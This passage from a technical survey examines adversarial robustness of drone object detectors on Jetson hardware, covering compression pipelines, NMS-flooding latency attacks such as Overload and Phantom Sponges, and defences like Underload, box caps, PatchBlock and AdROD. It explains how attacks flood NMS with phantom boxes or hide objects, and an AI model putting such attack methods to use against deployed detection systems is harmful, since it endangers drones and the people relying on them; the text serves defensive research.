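Yadulla, Konda and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*, combine structured pruning with robust distillation. They start from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 or WideResNet-34-10 and attach an extra output to each of several intermediate layers. The importance of layer i is its share of the total difference from the final output:

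Iᵢ = dᵢ / Σ dⱼ, with dᵢ = KL( Qᵢ(x), Q(x) )

Qᵢ is the prediction from layer i, and Q is the final prediction. If the two agree, the processing after layer i adds little, and the program deletes more of that layer's filters. Early layers usually differ most from the final output, so they keep more filters. The team calls this pruning guided by the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a network changes during training, but the formulas contain no such kernel.

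The pruned network then learns from the original, with the loss computed only on pictures that the original classifies correctly. This removes the original's wrong answers from the training signal but keeps its confident answers on difficult pictures, and Lee and Chung found such answers harmful.

Yadulla and colleagues report that their method is more accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255 than three standard pruning methods at every level of computation. Their evidence is hard to assess because they present the scores only as curves and give none for the attacks they mention that are adapted to the defence. The abstract also names CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the experiments use Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The combination of methods is sensible, but these results are not a good reason to choose it over TwinRep or HARP.

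*Exploring Novel Perspectives on Model Compression Techniques* (2025) compares pruning, distillation and quantization at a budget of 8/255 and ranks quantization first. The table shows some of its scores.

| Network | Compression | PGD | Stronger version of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 44% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 | Pruned to a sixteenth, fine-tuned | 42% | 36% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | HYDRA, 99% of weights deleted | 8% | 8% |
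| MobileNetV2 | Distilled with RSLAD | 46% | 42% |
| WideResNet | 1-bit weights and activations | 56% | – |

The ranking is unreliable. HYDRA scores 8% here, but it scored 47.3% in its original paper with the same architecture and the same share of weights deleted. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test set of about 50 pictures. With so few, a score of 44% has a standard error of 7 points, too large to distinguish most rows. The 1-bit network's 56% is probably too high. It has no score for the stronger attack, and the paper reporting the ranking suggests that rounding disrupts the gradients that attacks use, which would be gradient masking.

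### DUST-YOLO, from training to the Jetson

*DUST-YOLO* (2026) describes a pipeline for a drone detector that is complete except for adversarial training. The detector is based on YOLOv5 large, with an extra head for very small objects and transformer blocks that relate distant parts of the image. It starts with 45.5 million parameters.

The team chooses which channels to delete by the sum of their absolute weights. It deletes mostly from the deep layers and the neck, because detecting small objects depends on the early layers. The number of channels left is always a multiple of 32, which suits the Jetson's memory and processing units. The transformer blocks for medium and large objects shrink by about 90%, and those for small objects shrink much less. The team also cuts one stage of the backbone from nine repeated blocks to six. After several rounds of pruning and fine-tuning, the model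 still has 23.7 million parameters, about twice the upper limit for a compact detector.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) then prepares most of the convolutions for INT8 and leaves the transformer blocks in FP16. TensorRT compiles the result for a Jetson Orin NX. Nvidia's DeepStream software decodes and scales the video on dedicated parts of the chip while the network processes other frames. The table shows how these steps affect results on VisDrone.

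| Version | mAP50 | Network time | Frames per second, whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, FP32 | 44.9% | 62.7 ms | 8.4 |
| Pruned, FP32 | 45.1% | 48.4 ms | 9.3 |
| Original, FP16 | 44.9% | 28.9 ms | 11.3 |
| Pruned, FP16 | 45.1% | 23.7 ms | 12.2 |
| Original, INT8 and FP16 | 43.6% | 23.3 ms | 12.2 |
| Pruned, INT8 and FP16 | 43.7% | 18.9 ms | 14.1 |
| The same, with DeepStream | 43.7% | 18.9 ms | 27.5 |

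Pruning cut the number of parameters by 48% but the network's running time by only 18% to 23%. Switching from FP32 to FP16 saved far more time without reducing accuracy. The team attributes the slight rise in accuracy after pruning to less overfitting, though the extra rounds of fine-tuning could also explain it.

The finished system runs at 27.5 frames per second, which works out to 36.3 milliseconds per frame, slightly more than the frame budget of 33.3. Because DeepStream works on several frames at once, the delay between the camera and the detector's output may be longer than 36.3 milliseconds.

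DUST-YOLO's advantage over small YOLO models is also less certain than it looks. The team measured YOLOv8 small at 38.6% mAP50 and 33.7 milliseconds on the same type of Jetson. Wang and colleagues' compiled version took 18.2 milliseconds, so the DUST-YOLO comparison may have used a slower, higher-precision version.

DUST-YOLO reports no adversarial test. As it stands, its pipeline would preserve robustness poorly, because it prunes channels by weight magnitude and fine-tunes on clean images. Building a robust version would require measuring robustness again at several points.

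| Step | What could change robustness | What to test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, to be added | Sets the starting level | PGD and new patches against the full detector |
| Each round of pruning and fine-tuning | Deleted channels, clean fine-tuning pictures | New PGD attacks and patches against the pruned detector |
| QAT | Rounding and further weight updates | PGD with surrogate gradients, plus attacks transferred from the pruned FP32 version |
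| TensorRT compilation | Merged layers, different arithmetic | Transferred and output-only attacks on the engine, with a newly chosen score threshold |
| DeepStream | Video decoding, scaling and colour conversion | Printed patches filmed by the drone's camera |

Testing only the final engine would reveal a loss of robustness but not which step caused it. A patch made for the unpruned detector may fail on the pruned one simply because the two networks differ, so new attacks also have to be generated after each step.

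None of the studies discussed here applies adversarial training, pruning and quantization to a drone detector and then attacks the result on the device. Until someone runs that experiment, a cautious team could adversarially train the detector while pruning its channels, then deploy it in FP16. For DUST-YOLO, stopping at FP16 would add 4.8 milliseconds to the network time, raise mAP50 by 1.4 points and make the QAT tests unnecessary. It might not lower the frame rate, because the network takes only about half of the 36.3 milliseconds and DeepStream runs the other stages in parallel. The larger drawback would be the computation needed for adversarial training. The DUST-YOLO team trained its detector for 300 passes through the data, and four PGD steps per update would multiply that computation by about five, before any rounds of pruning.

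## Attacks that slow the detector down

A latency attack makes the detector finish late. On a drone flying at 20 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds puts every estimated position 2 metres behind, even if all the boxes are right. The network takes about the same time for every image, because the amount of arithmetic depends only on the input size. Most latency attacks on detectors exploit NMS, the step that removes duplicate boxes, because it takes longer when it receives more boxes.

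### Why NMS slows down

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, divide NMS into four steps:

1. Delete every candidate whose score is below the threshold. This takes time in proportion to the number of candidates.
2. Sort the C boxes that remain by score, which takes time in proportion to C log C.
3. Calculate the overlap of every pair of boxes. There are C(C − 1)/2 pairs.
4. Go down the sorted list, keep each box that is still there, and delete the lower boxes that overlap it too much. If few boxes overlap, this step also visits nearly every pair.

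The last two steps make the time grow with the square of C. The clean pictures that Chen and colleagues list for YOLOv5 small produced at most 234 boxes for the sorting step, or about 27,000 pairs. An attacked picture with 24,000 boxes produces 288 million pairs.

A graphics chip compares many pairs of boxes at once, so extra boxes add almost no time until all its cores are busy. Wang and colleagues therefore treat NMS time as constant up to a threshold and proportional to the square of the number of boxes beyond it. On a Jetson NX, YOLOv5 small took 14 to 17 milliseconds for clean pictures, 18.7 for an attacked one with 4,098 boxes, and 217.8 with 24,000 boxes.

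*Overload* concludes that the number of boxes dominates the running time, but its measurements fit the square law only roughly. One picture with 23,112 boxes took 122.2 milliseconds and another with 24,859 took 293.8. Under the square law, the second would have taken only about 16% longer, so something else must also have affected the time.

### Flooding NMS with phantom objects

YOLOv5 produces about 25,200 candidate boxes for every 640×640 image, three for each grid cell, and normally gives almost all of them scores near zero. A latency attack changes the pixels so that thousands of these candidates score above the threshold and enter NMS as phantom objects.

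*Daedalus* (2021) shrank the phantom boxes so that they barely overlapped and NMS could not merge them, although it mainly aimed to fill the output with false detections. *Phantom Sponges* (2023) used a single perturbation for many images and tried to preserve the real detections to make the attack harder to notice. *Overload* raised the candidates' confidence directly, spread the phantom boxes across the image, and targeted edge hardware.

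These attacks mostly alter the digital image, which limits their use against a drone, but physical versions exist. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a projector attack on driving systems that increased the number of detected objects by 506% and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Projecting a pattern onto the ground for a drone to see in daylight would be much harder. A poisoned model is a more plausible route, since drone makers buy ready-made models and share updated parameters between units. The survey includes a backdoor that slows NMS only on images containing a trigger.

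An attacker also needs the exact model, which they could recover from a crashed drone, for example. Chen and colleagues' *Overload* images did not transfer between sizes of YOLOv5, although a single perturbation computed on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 small together flooded both with candidate boxes. *Latency NMS Attacks*, by Monteuuis and colleagues, re-tested four published attacks on 15 YOLO models and found no transfer between versions or sizes. *Overload* images still worked after the model was converted to INT8, so quantization offers little protection.

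### How many boxes the hardware can handle

Wang and colleagues model NMS time with two terms and require the total to fit into what is left of the frame budget:

α·C²/S + β·C/B < T − T_backbone

C is the number of boxes entering NMS, S the speed at which the chip computes overlaps, and B the bandwidth between the graphics chip and the main processor. T is the frame budget and T_backbone the time the network takes. The constants α and β come from timing the device. The largest tolerable number of boxes is the positive solution of this quadratic:

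C_max = (S/2α) · [ −β/B + √( β²/B² + 4α·(T − T_backbone)/S ) ]

The formula printed in the paper omits the term −β/B and has a minus sign under the root, which would mean that a device with more spare time can tolerate fewer boxes. The version Wang and colleagues published at CVPR 2025 repeats the error.

As an illustration with invented constants, suppose that α/S is 0.0000002 milliseconds, β/B is 0.0002 milliseconds, and the network takes 19.3 of the 33.3 milliseconds. That leaves 14 for NMS:

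C_max = ( −0.0002 + √(0.00000004 + 0.0000112) ) / 0.0000004 ≈ 7,900

At that count, computing overlaps takes 12.4 milliseconds and transferring data takes 1.6. Computing overlaps twice as fast would raise the limit only to about 10,900, because the work grows with the square of the count. With these constants, the printed formula requires the square root of a negative number.

YOLOv8 can send at most 8,400 candidates to NMS. On this hypothetical device, processing all of them would take 15.8 milliseconds, just over the limit. Processing YOLOv5's 25,200 boxes would take 132 milliseconds.

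On a desktop card, overlap computation is much faster, but the boxes have to be copied between the card's memory and the processor's. If overlaps took a twentieth of the time and each transfer five times as long, 25,200 boxes would need about 32 milliseconds, four fifths of it for data transfer. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on real hardware: overlap computation was the bottleneck on two Jetson modules, which have 384 and 1,024 cores, while data transfer was the bottleneck on two desktop cards. A Jetson's processor and graphics unit share the same memory, which probably also makes transfers faster than on a desktop card.

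The next table gives their measurements for compiled detectors at full precision, in milliseconds per picture. Underload is their defence.

| Detector | Hardware | Clean | Overload attack | Overload attack, with Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 small | Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 31.0 |
| YOLOv5 small | Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 19.9 |
| YOLOv5 small | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 | 28.6 | 6.3 |
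| YOLOv8 small | Jetson Xavier NX | 42.2 | 45.7 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv8 small | Jetson Orin NX | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv8 small | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The attack more than quadrupled YOLOv5's time on the Orin NX but added only 3.5 milliseconds to YOLOv8's. This is probably because YOLOv8 has a lower maximum number of candidates, since *Overload* could push nearly all of them over the threshold (8,313 of 8,400 in a typical picture). A drone with YOLOv5 is therefore badly exposed, while one with YOLOv8 is in danger only if it has almost no time to spare. Scaleout's drone had about 3 milliseconds to spare, and its Orin Nano is a weaker module than the Orin NX.

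Monteuuis and colleagues are more dismissive, calling these attacks in their current form "just fantasy". Part of the disagreement is about how much delay is acceptable. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the re-test measured NMS time for artificial box counts and compared it with application limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The 87.7 milliseconds that YOLOv5 took on the Orin NX is within the strictest of these limits but more than two and a half times a drone's frame budget. The 418.5 milliseconds on the older Xavier NX is harder to reconcile with the re-test's results and may come from a different implementation of NMS.

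### Underload: training against phantoms

Wang and colleagues' defence, Underload, uses adversarial training with the usual min-max objective. They perturb the training images to raise the objectness loss, which is a good substitute for a latency attack. For a candidate with no object, this loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted objectness. It rises from 0.1 at p = 0.1 to 2.3 at p = 0.9, so an attack that raises it on empty background produces phantom detections.

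To check the substitution, they perturbed VOC images with a latency attack and, separately, with an attack on the objectness loss, then compared the network's outputs. The cosine similarity was between 0.875 and 0.95, compared with 0 to 0.2 for an attack on the class loss. In YOLOv8, the class scores play the role of objectness.

Underload also confines the perturbations to the background. Phantoms appeared there first during the attacks and needed smaller changes than phantoms placed on real objects. A mask over each labelled object keeps its pixels clean, so the detector trains less on attacked versions of the objects it has to find. In tests with masks from 10% to 150% of the object's size, clean accuracy rose steadily with mask size, while robust accuracy peaked with masks of about 90%.

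The mask starts at the full size of the object. After each round of training, the program counts the boxes that the attacked detector sends to NMS. As long as the count exceeds the hardware's limit, the program shrinks the mask, which exposes more of the picture to perturbation, and trains again. The paper's pseudocode instead enlarges the mask and continues while the count is below the limit, so anyone repeating the work should follow the description in the text.

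On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload brought the frame rate under attack back up from 13 to 43 frames per second. For YOLOv5 small on VOC, it raised mAP50 from 7.5% to 61.3% under Phantom Sponges and from 4.5% to 53.3% under Overload. The next table covers the two newer detectors under Overload, with MTD, the general-purpose adversarial training method, for comparison.

| Detector | Dataset | Clean, normal | Clean, Underload | Attacked, normal | Attacked, MTD | Attacked, Underload |
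|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 small | VOC | 73.3% | 68.9% | 4.5% | 49.4% | 53.3% |
| YOLOv5 small | COCO | 51.3% | 43.6% | 7.9% | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| YOLOv5 small | BDD | 50.7% | 34.6% | 4.7% | 24.5% | 26.5% |
| YOLOv8 small | VOC | 82.5% | 72.6% | 7.7% | 53.0% | 66.5% |
| YOLOv8 small | COCO | 57.7% | 45.7% | 20.1% | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| YOLOv8 small | BDD | 53.4% | 39.3% | 5.7% | 34.3% | 36.0% |

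With the defense, YOLOv5 small loses 4.4 points on clean VOC pictures but 16.1 on clean BDD pictures, where it scores only 0.6 points above MTD. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to BDD's large background, which is open to attack. The mask also has little effect when objects are small, because keeping them clean leaves almost the whole picture perturbed, as in ordinary adversarial training. BDD is the dataset closest to a drone's view, and 16.1 points is a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that barely slows YOLOv8.

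The test attacks were much stronger than the training budget of 1/255, or one brightness level. Their perturbations could have a total length of up to 70, an average of about 16 levels per colour value for a 640×640 colour picture with brightness from 0 to 1. With a limit of 20, or between 4 and 5 levels, even the undefended YOLOv5 small still scored at least 66.1% on VOC, little affected by the attacks, so flooding a detector evidently takes a fairly large perturbation.

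Surprisingly, training at one level protects against sixteen. The detector may have learned to ignore phantoms, or the three attacks may miss its remaining weaknesses. The survey found no tests of this kind of defence against a latency attack designed to beat it.

### Limiting the number of boxes

A simpler remedy is to cap the number of boxes, and where the cap is applied matters more than its size. The NMS function from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, applies one cap before computing overlaps and another afterward. The first defaults to 30,000 boxes, more than either detector can produce, so it never takes effect. The second limits the output to 300 detections, but by then NMS has already computed the overlaps.

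When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the second cap from 300 to 10, the number of detections under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. According to the survey, a cap of 10 guarantees at most 10 detections, and the result doesn't measure how long NMS took. Lowering this cap can reduce the load on the software that uses the detections, but to protect NMS itself, a team has to lower the first cap.

Wang and colleagues object that any limit is hard to choose, because a high one lets phantoms through and a low one rejects real objects in crowded scenes. This is less of a problem for a cap before NMS, because attacked pictures produce far more candidate boxes than normal ones. VisDrone's training pictures contain 53 labelled objects on average. If each object produces about ten candidates, as in some of Chen and colleagues' clean pictures for *Overload*, a typical aerial scene would send roughly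 500 boxes to NMS. A cap of 3,000 would leave ample room for most scenes, and NMS on 3,000 boxes would take 2.4 milliseconds with the illustrative Jetson constants. Very crowded scenes might exceed the cap, so a team should check it against its own footage.

Such a cap does not reduce clean accuracy until a scene reaches it, and it needs no retraining. But it keeps the boxes with the highest scores, so an attacker who gives the phantoms higher scores than the real objects can push the real ones off the list. This turns the latency attack into a hiding attack, in which the detector finishes the frame on time but misses real objects. The survey also reports a lack of measurements of NMS time under attack at different values of this cap.

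Ultralytics' function also has a time limit, after which it skips the remaining images in a batch. On a drone that processes one frame at a time, such a limit would help only if it interrupted the current frame, and the drone would then lose that frame's detections.

### Detectors without NMS

Removing NMS removes its delay. Wang and colleagues considered this the comprehensive solution but judged that detectors without NMS were far from real-time speed on edge hardware. That speed judgment no longer holds. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head*, Farooqui, Taha and colleagues (2026) trained several nano models on VisDrone and timed them in FP16 on two Jetson modules.

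| Detector | Uses NMS | Jetson Orin Nano | Jetson AGX Orin | mAP50 on VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 nano | Yes | 24.1 ms | 8.4 ms | 27.4% |
| YOLOv8 nano | Yes | 33.7 ms | 12.8 ms | 32.1% |
| YOLO11 nano | Yes | 26.8 ms | 9.2 ms | 32.2% |
| YOLOv10 nano | No | 31.2 ms | 11.5 ms | 31.8% |

YOLOv10 nano fits the frame budget even on the small module, and is slightly faster than YOLOv8 nano at almost the same accuracy. YOLO11 nano, which still uses NMS, is faster than both, so dropping NMS does not guarantee more speed. YOLO26 also runs comfortably in real time, at least on the larger module. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran YOLO26 nano with a tracker on an AGX Orin, and 99% of frames took no more than about 7 milliseconds under a mild attack. That figure excludes the time for preparing the image and decoding the output.

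YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the transformer-based RT-DETR do the same amount of computation however many objects they find. In the *TrackFlood* experiments, their running time under attack was 0.99 to 1.01 times normal. Wang and colleagues had found the same for RT-DETR on pictures with up to 100 real objects.

The attack can still overload the next step, the tracker, which matches each new detection to the objects it has followed through earlier frames. With T tracked objects and D detections, the tracker fills a table of T × D comparisons, and finding the best assignment can take time that grows with the cube of the larger number. Phantoms that become tracked objects stay in memory for up to 30 frames after they disappear, so the table keeps growing while the attack lasts.

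*TrackFlood* tested this on driving videos with one fixed perturbation for each detector and budget. The table shows the combined time for the detector and tracker as a multiple of the normal time, with the share of frames that took longer than 33 milliseconds in brackets. ByteTrack and OC-SORT are two common trackers.

| Detector | Tracker | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 nano | ByteTrack | 1.47 (0%) | 2.59 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) |
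| YOLOv10 nano | OC-SORT | 2.11 (0%) | 4.37 (17%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26 nano | ByteTrack | 1.18 (0%) | 3.08 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) |
| YOLO26 nano | OC-SORT | 1.37 (0%) | 5.17 (69%) | 5.09 (72%) |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, no frame was late. YOLO26 also resisted the strongest attack better than YOLOv10, because the perturbation produced at most about 98 detections per frame on YOLO26, compared with 238 on YOLOv10. The danger to a drone with either detector looks small, because a budget of 32/255 visibly changes the picture and the attack assumes access to the camera frames.

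But an Orin Nano has less time to spare than the AGX Orin, since YOLOv10 nano leaves only 2.1 milliseconds of the frame budget. In another run on the AGX Orin, ByteTrack alone took 2.3 milliseconds normally and 3.6 under attack, and the Orin Nano's processor is slower. A small drone that runs the detector and tracker one after the other could therefore miss its deadline even at 8/255. Running the tracker on the processor while the graphics unit works on the next frame would absorb the delay, as long as the tracker remained faster than the detector.

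Capping the number of detections works here too, but it also removes detections when there is no attack. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues passed at most 5 of YOLO26's detections per frame to the tracker. This reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.03 times the normal time but lost a third of the detections in clean frames. A cap of 10 kept 95% of them but reduced the slowdown only to 1.10. YOLO26 made about 6 detections per frame in driving videos, far fewer than it would in a busy aerial scene, so a drone would need a much higher cap.

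Caps inside the tracker can be more selective. The survey describes TrackShield, which limits how many boxes and tracked objects enter each matching step and deletes tracks that are probably phantoms. Against a strong attack on a detector with NMS, it cut tracking time on an AGX Orin from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds and added about 1 millisecond per frame. It did not restore the tracker's accuracy, so a drone using it would respond in time but could still follow the wrong object.

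### Attacks on adaptive precision

Some networks save time by doing less computation on easy images, and an attack can remove that saving. QuantAttack (2025) targets vision transformers with dynamic quantization, which determine at run time which values need high precision. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, it forces as much of the computation as possible to run at high precision, which increases running time, memory use and energy consumption.

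QuantAttack should not slow the fixed INT8 engines that drones normally use, because the compiler chooses the precision of every layer before the flight. An attacked picture can push activations outside the calibrated range, which may reduce accuracy but does not switch the layer to slower arithmetic. The simpler kind of dynamic quantization, which only recalculates the range, takes about the same time for every picture, so it is not vulnerable to QuantAttack either. A drone would be at risk if its network changed precision from one picture to the next or stopped early on easy ones. Its designers would then have to allow enough time per frame for the slowest path through the network, since an attacker could force the drone to take that path on every frame.

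## Defences that run on the drone and the time they take

Adversarial training adds no computation during flight, but it requires retraining the detector, which a team that buys a ready-made model may be unable to do. Run-time defences act on each frame as it arrives, by cleaning the picture, running extra detectors or comparing the output with earlier frames. Nearly all of them add processing time, and Scaleout's drone had about 3 milliseconds per frame to spare.

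### Filtering patches out of the picture

*PatchBlock* removes patches before the picture reaches the detector, in three steps:

1. It cuts the picture into chunks 50 pixels wide.
2. It calculates how well the pixel values in each chunk predict those in the neighbouring chunks. Patches produce unusually high values. An isolation forest then splits the chunks into smaller and smaller groups, and a chunk that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as an outlier. PatchBlock saves time by choosing splits that separate the values well, where a standard isolation forest splits at random.
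3. It compresses the most unusual 1% of chunks with singular value decomposition, which writes a chunk as a sum of simple patterns and drops the weakest. The chunk keeps 85% to 90% of its information.

On INRIA, a set of photographs of people, a patch lowered YOLOv4's score from 100% to 14.28%, and the filter restored it to 92.86%. On a second dataset, CASIA, the score fell to 17.07% and recovered to 100%. The test sets may have been very small, since the percentages would fit as few as 14 INRIA images (13/14 is 92.86%) and 41 CASIA images (7/41 is 17.07%). With 14 images, the 95% confidence interval for the restored INRIA score would run from about 69% to 99%.

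The filter took 0.782 seconds per INRIA image on a Jetson Orin and 1.384 seconds on an Orin Nano. The PatchBlock team considers this feasible for real-time applications, but in 1.384 seconds a camera running at 30 frames per second captures about 41 frames, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 21 metres. Even a laptop with an eight-core processor needed 0.326 seconds, so a somewhat faster Jetson would not solve the problem.

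PatchBlock runs on the CPU while the detector runs on the GPU, and it processes two to four images at a time to keep both busy. The detector still can't start on a frame until the filter has finished with it. Even if filtering four images took no longer than filtering one, an Orin Nano would deliver fewer than three frames per second, each more than a second old. The arrangement suits the image classifiers PatchBlock was tested with, which were slow enough that the filter took only two to four times as long as the classifier. With a detector that takes 30 milliseconds, the filter takes about 46 times as long as the detector.

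The INRIA images were only 416 pixels wide. Increasing the width from 224 to 416 pixels multiplied the number of pixels by 3.4 and the time on the Orin Nano by 4.4, so a 640-pixel image would probably take more than 3 seconds.

The filter may fail differently on aerial images. From 60 metres up, an A0 patch is about 11 pixels wide and would fill only 5% of a chunk, perhaps too little to make the chunk an outlier. A lone car in an empty field would fill nearly 30%, so the filter might compress the car itself. PatchBlock assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but reports no attack designed to get past it.

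Jedi, an older filter that looks for regions with unusually unpredictable pixel values, is slower still, taking 1.133 seconds per image against 0.317 for PatchBlock in the same paper. The paper doesn't name the device used for this comparison, though 0.317 seconds matches PatchBlock's time for 224-pixel images on the Orin Nano.

A small neural network can do the cleaning much faster. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, built one for drones with only 1.2 million parameters. They pasted ordinary textures onto vehicles in VisDrone images and trained the network to restore the original pixels, without showing it any adversarial patches. It added about 4% to the processing time per image, on hardware they do not name. That would be 1.2 milliseconds for a detector that takes 30 milliseconds per image. Their detectors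 had 7 to 21 million parameters, and the percentage would be higher for a nano model.

The filter gave modest protection, lowering the patches' average success rate across seven detectors from 84% to 59%. Plain grey squares of the same size hid 53% of the vehicles from undefended detectors, so the filter seems to remove most of the optimised pattern's advantage but much less of the effect of covering a fifth of the vehicle.

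Pathak and colleagues warn that patches with unfamiliar textures are likely to escape the filter. They optimised their patches against the detectors alone, so the 59% does not cover attacks designed with the filter in mind. They also excluded vehicles that covered less than 0.1% of the image. With the 60-degree lens from the earlier example, a car falls below that size when the drone is above about 80 metres. Their physical test used toy cars photographed from a height of up to 6 feet.

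*AntiStyler*, which presents a newer filter that masks pixels with the random-looking style of a patch, lists impractical processing times and lower accuracy on clean images as frequent problems with earlier defences.

### Adding a class for patches

A detector can also learn to report patches as objects, which requires retraining but adds almost nothing to the running time. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) added a "patch" class to the last layer of YOLOv2, giving each candidate box one more score. They trained this detector, Ad-YOLO, on ordinary pictures and on pictures of people carrying 160 different patches, with both the person and the patch labelled.

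Ad-YOLO's clean mAP50 on VOC was 72.35%, compared with 73.05% for the original YOLOv2. When Ji and colleagues optimised a new patch against each detector, average precision for people fell to 33.93% with YOLOv2 and 80.31% with Ad-YOLO. Part of that gain may come from training on images of people with patches rather than from the extra class. Bayer and colleagues found that training on fixed patches left YOLOv10 vulnerable to new ones, so testing Ad-YOLO against one attack method is not enough to show that it is safe.

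In *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) trained Ad_YOLO+ on COCO plus VisDrone drone pictures containing patches. They then tested it in a simulator in which a vehicle or aircraft follows a car. Their main version uses YOLOv5 extra-large, which has more than 80 million parameters, but they also tried smaller sizes. They measured the speeds below on a desktop RTX 2080 Ti.

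| Base model | Frames per second | Clean accuracy | mAP50 with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 nano | 60 | 47.1% | 0.02% |
| YOLOv5 small | 48 | 56.8% | 0.18% |
| YOLOv5 medium | 35 | 76.4% | 59.13% |
| YOLOv5 large | 28 | 78.91% | 67.1% |
| YOLOv5 extra-large | 18 | 85.4% | 74.63% |

If these figures are right, the two compact versions have no protection, and the only versions that work are too large for a small drone. The drop from 59% to under 1% between neighbouring sizes would be the sharpest effect of model size in any experiment discussed so far.

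The figures are unreliable, however. The values 59.13%, 78.91% and 85.4% also appear elsewhere in the paper as the effect of patches on the undefended medium, large and extra-large models. In another comparison, most of the scores for YOLOv5 extra-large on COCO are those that Ji and colleagues published for YOLOv2 on VOC. For example, the score they published for aeroplanes is listed for giraffes. The paper also calls its robust accuracy provable but contains no proof. Its most believable finding is unfavourable to Ad_YOLO+, which failed to detect patches made from other datasets.

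A drone would need the patch class in a nano or small model. The extra output is small, since a YOLOv5 with 80 classes would produce 86 numbers for each candidate box instead of 85. Training is harder because it would have to include many kinds of patch at the sizes a drone's camera records. An 11-pixel patch covers little more than one cell of the finest grid, so the detector may often miss it.

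### Running random variants of the detector

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng et al., 2025) compared existing defences and found that adaptive attacks can largely bypass them, though defences with complex or random models held up relatively well. AdROD, a defence of this kind from Wu and colleagues, generates new variants of the detector for every frame, so an attacker cannot know which variants a patch has to fool.

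Small generator networks turn a list of random numbers into two thin matrices, A and B, for each layer they change. The layer's new weights are:

Θ′ = Θ + B · A

Θ is the layer's pretrained weights. For a small YOLO model, these generators have about 10 million parameters, compared with 635 million for generators that produce every weight directly.

The program uses the same random numbers to shuffle the pixels within each 4×4 block of the picture. Each variant gets its own shuffle, and the generators are trained to produce variants that work with their own shuffle. Against a patch on a stop sign, varying the weights alone lowered the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 61.3%, shuffling alone lowered it to 49.8%, and the two together lowered it to 19.5%.

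AdROD keeps the boxes that any of ten variants reports with a confidence of at least 0.5, plus the ten weaker boxes on which the variants disagree most about whether an object is present. Disagreement is a sign of an attack because a patch usually fools some variants and not others. Keeping every box would lower clean mAP50 from 56.2% to 42.4%, largely because of false detections. Merging the selected boxes with the original detector's output gives a clean mAP50 of 54.1%.

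The table compares this continuous version of AdROD with other defences for the same detector. Time is a multiple of the undefended detector's time, and the last four columns show how often the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Time | Clean mAP50 | Stop sign | Stop sign, smooth patch | Person, square patch | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 56.2% | 72.8% | 37.5% | 58.7% | 91.3% |
| Smoothing sharp regions (LGS) | 1.1 | 47.2% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
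| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 53.7% | 75.1% | 36.0% | 56.7% | 89.5% |
| Finding and removing patches (SAC) | 5.6 | 55.8% | 72.8% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 64.4% |
| Jedi | – | – | 65.5% | 48.3% | 33.2% | 88.2% |
| Detection on masked copies (ObjectSeeker) | 96.6 | 55.7% | 65.1% | 28.7% | 33.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1 | 53.9% | 19.0% | 9.3% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| AdROD, ten variants | 13.1 | 54.1% | 19.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 24.7% |

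How well the filters work depends on what the patch looks like. SAC works well against square, noisy patches on people but has no effect on the stop-sign patches. LGS and Jedi make the smooth patch more successful than it is with no defence. Adversarial training does slightly better than AdROD on the object it was trained to protect, but it doesn't protect against patches on people. AdROD has the most consistent results. All the test pictures are ground-level scenes with patches added digitally.

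Wu and colleagues also attacked AdROD with knowledge of its design. Their attacker could use the generators to produce practice variants but did not know the random numbers in use at the time. The best patch succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a patch made without this knowledge. A further attack designed to reduce the disagreement between variants did no better.

These tests probably don't show the worst case. When the attacker optimised a patch against ten practice variants instead of two, the patch's success rate fell to between 22% and 33%, even against the undefended detector. A patch that usually fails to hide a sign from an undefended detector is a poor test of a defence, and a longer or better optimisation might produce a more effective patch.

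AdROD is too slow for a drone when it uses ten model variants, which lower the frame rate on a Jetson AGX Xavier from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. Running the variants takes about 72% of AdROD's time and generating their weights only about 13%, so faster generation would help little. AdROD also needs an inference engine that accepts new weights on every frame, but a drone's engine normally has its weights fixed at compilation.

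### Switching the defence on when an object vanishes

AdROD's on-demand mode runs only the ordinary detector until an object disappears unexpectedly. A Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position and size from its previous motion, tracks everything the detector finds. An object that drives away or passes behind a building usually shrinks in the picture before it disappears. If an object vanishes without shrinking, the program puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If the detector misses it for three frames in a row, the program starts generating variants and runs them one after another until they have found every object on the list.

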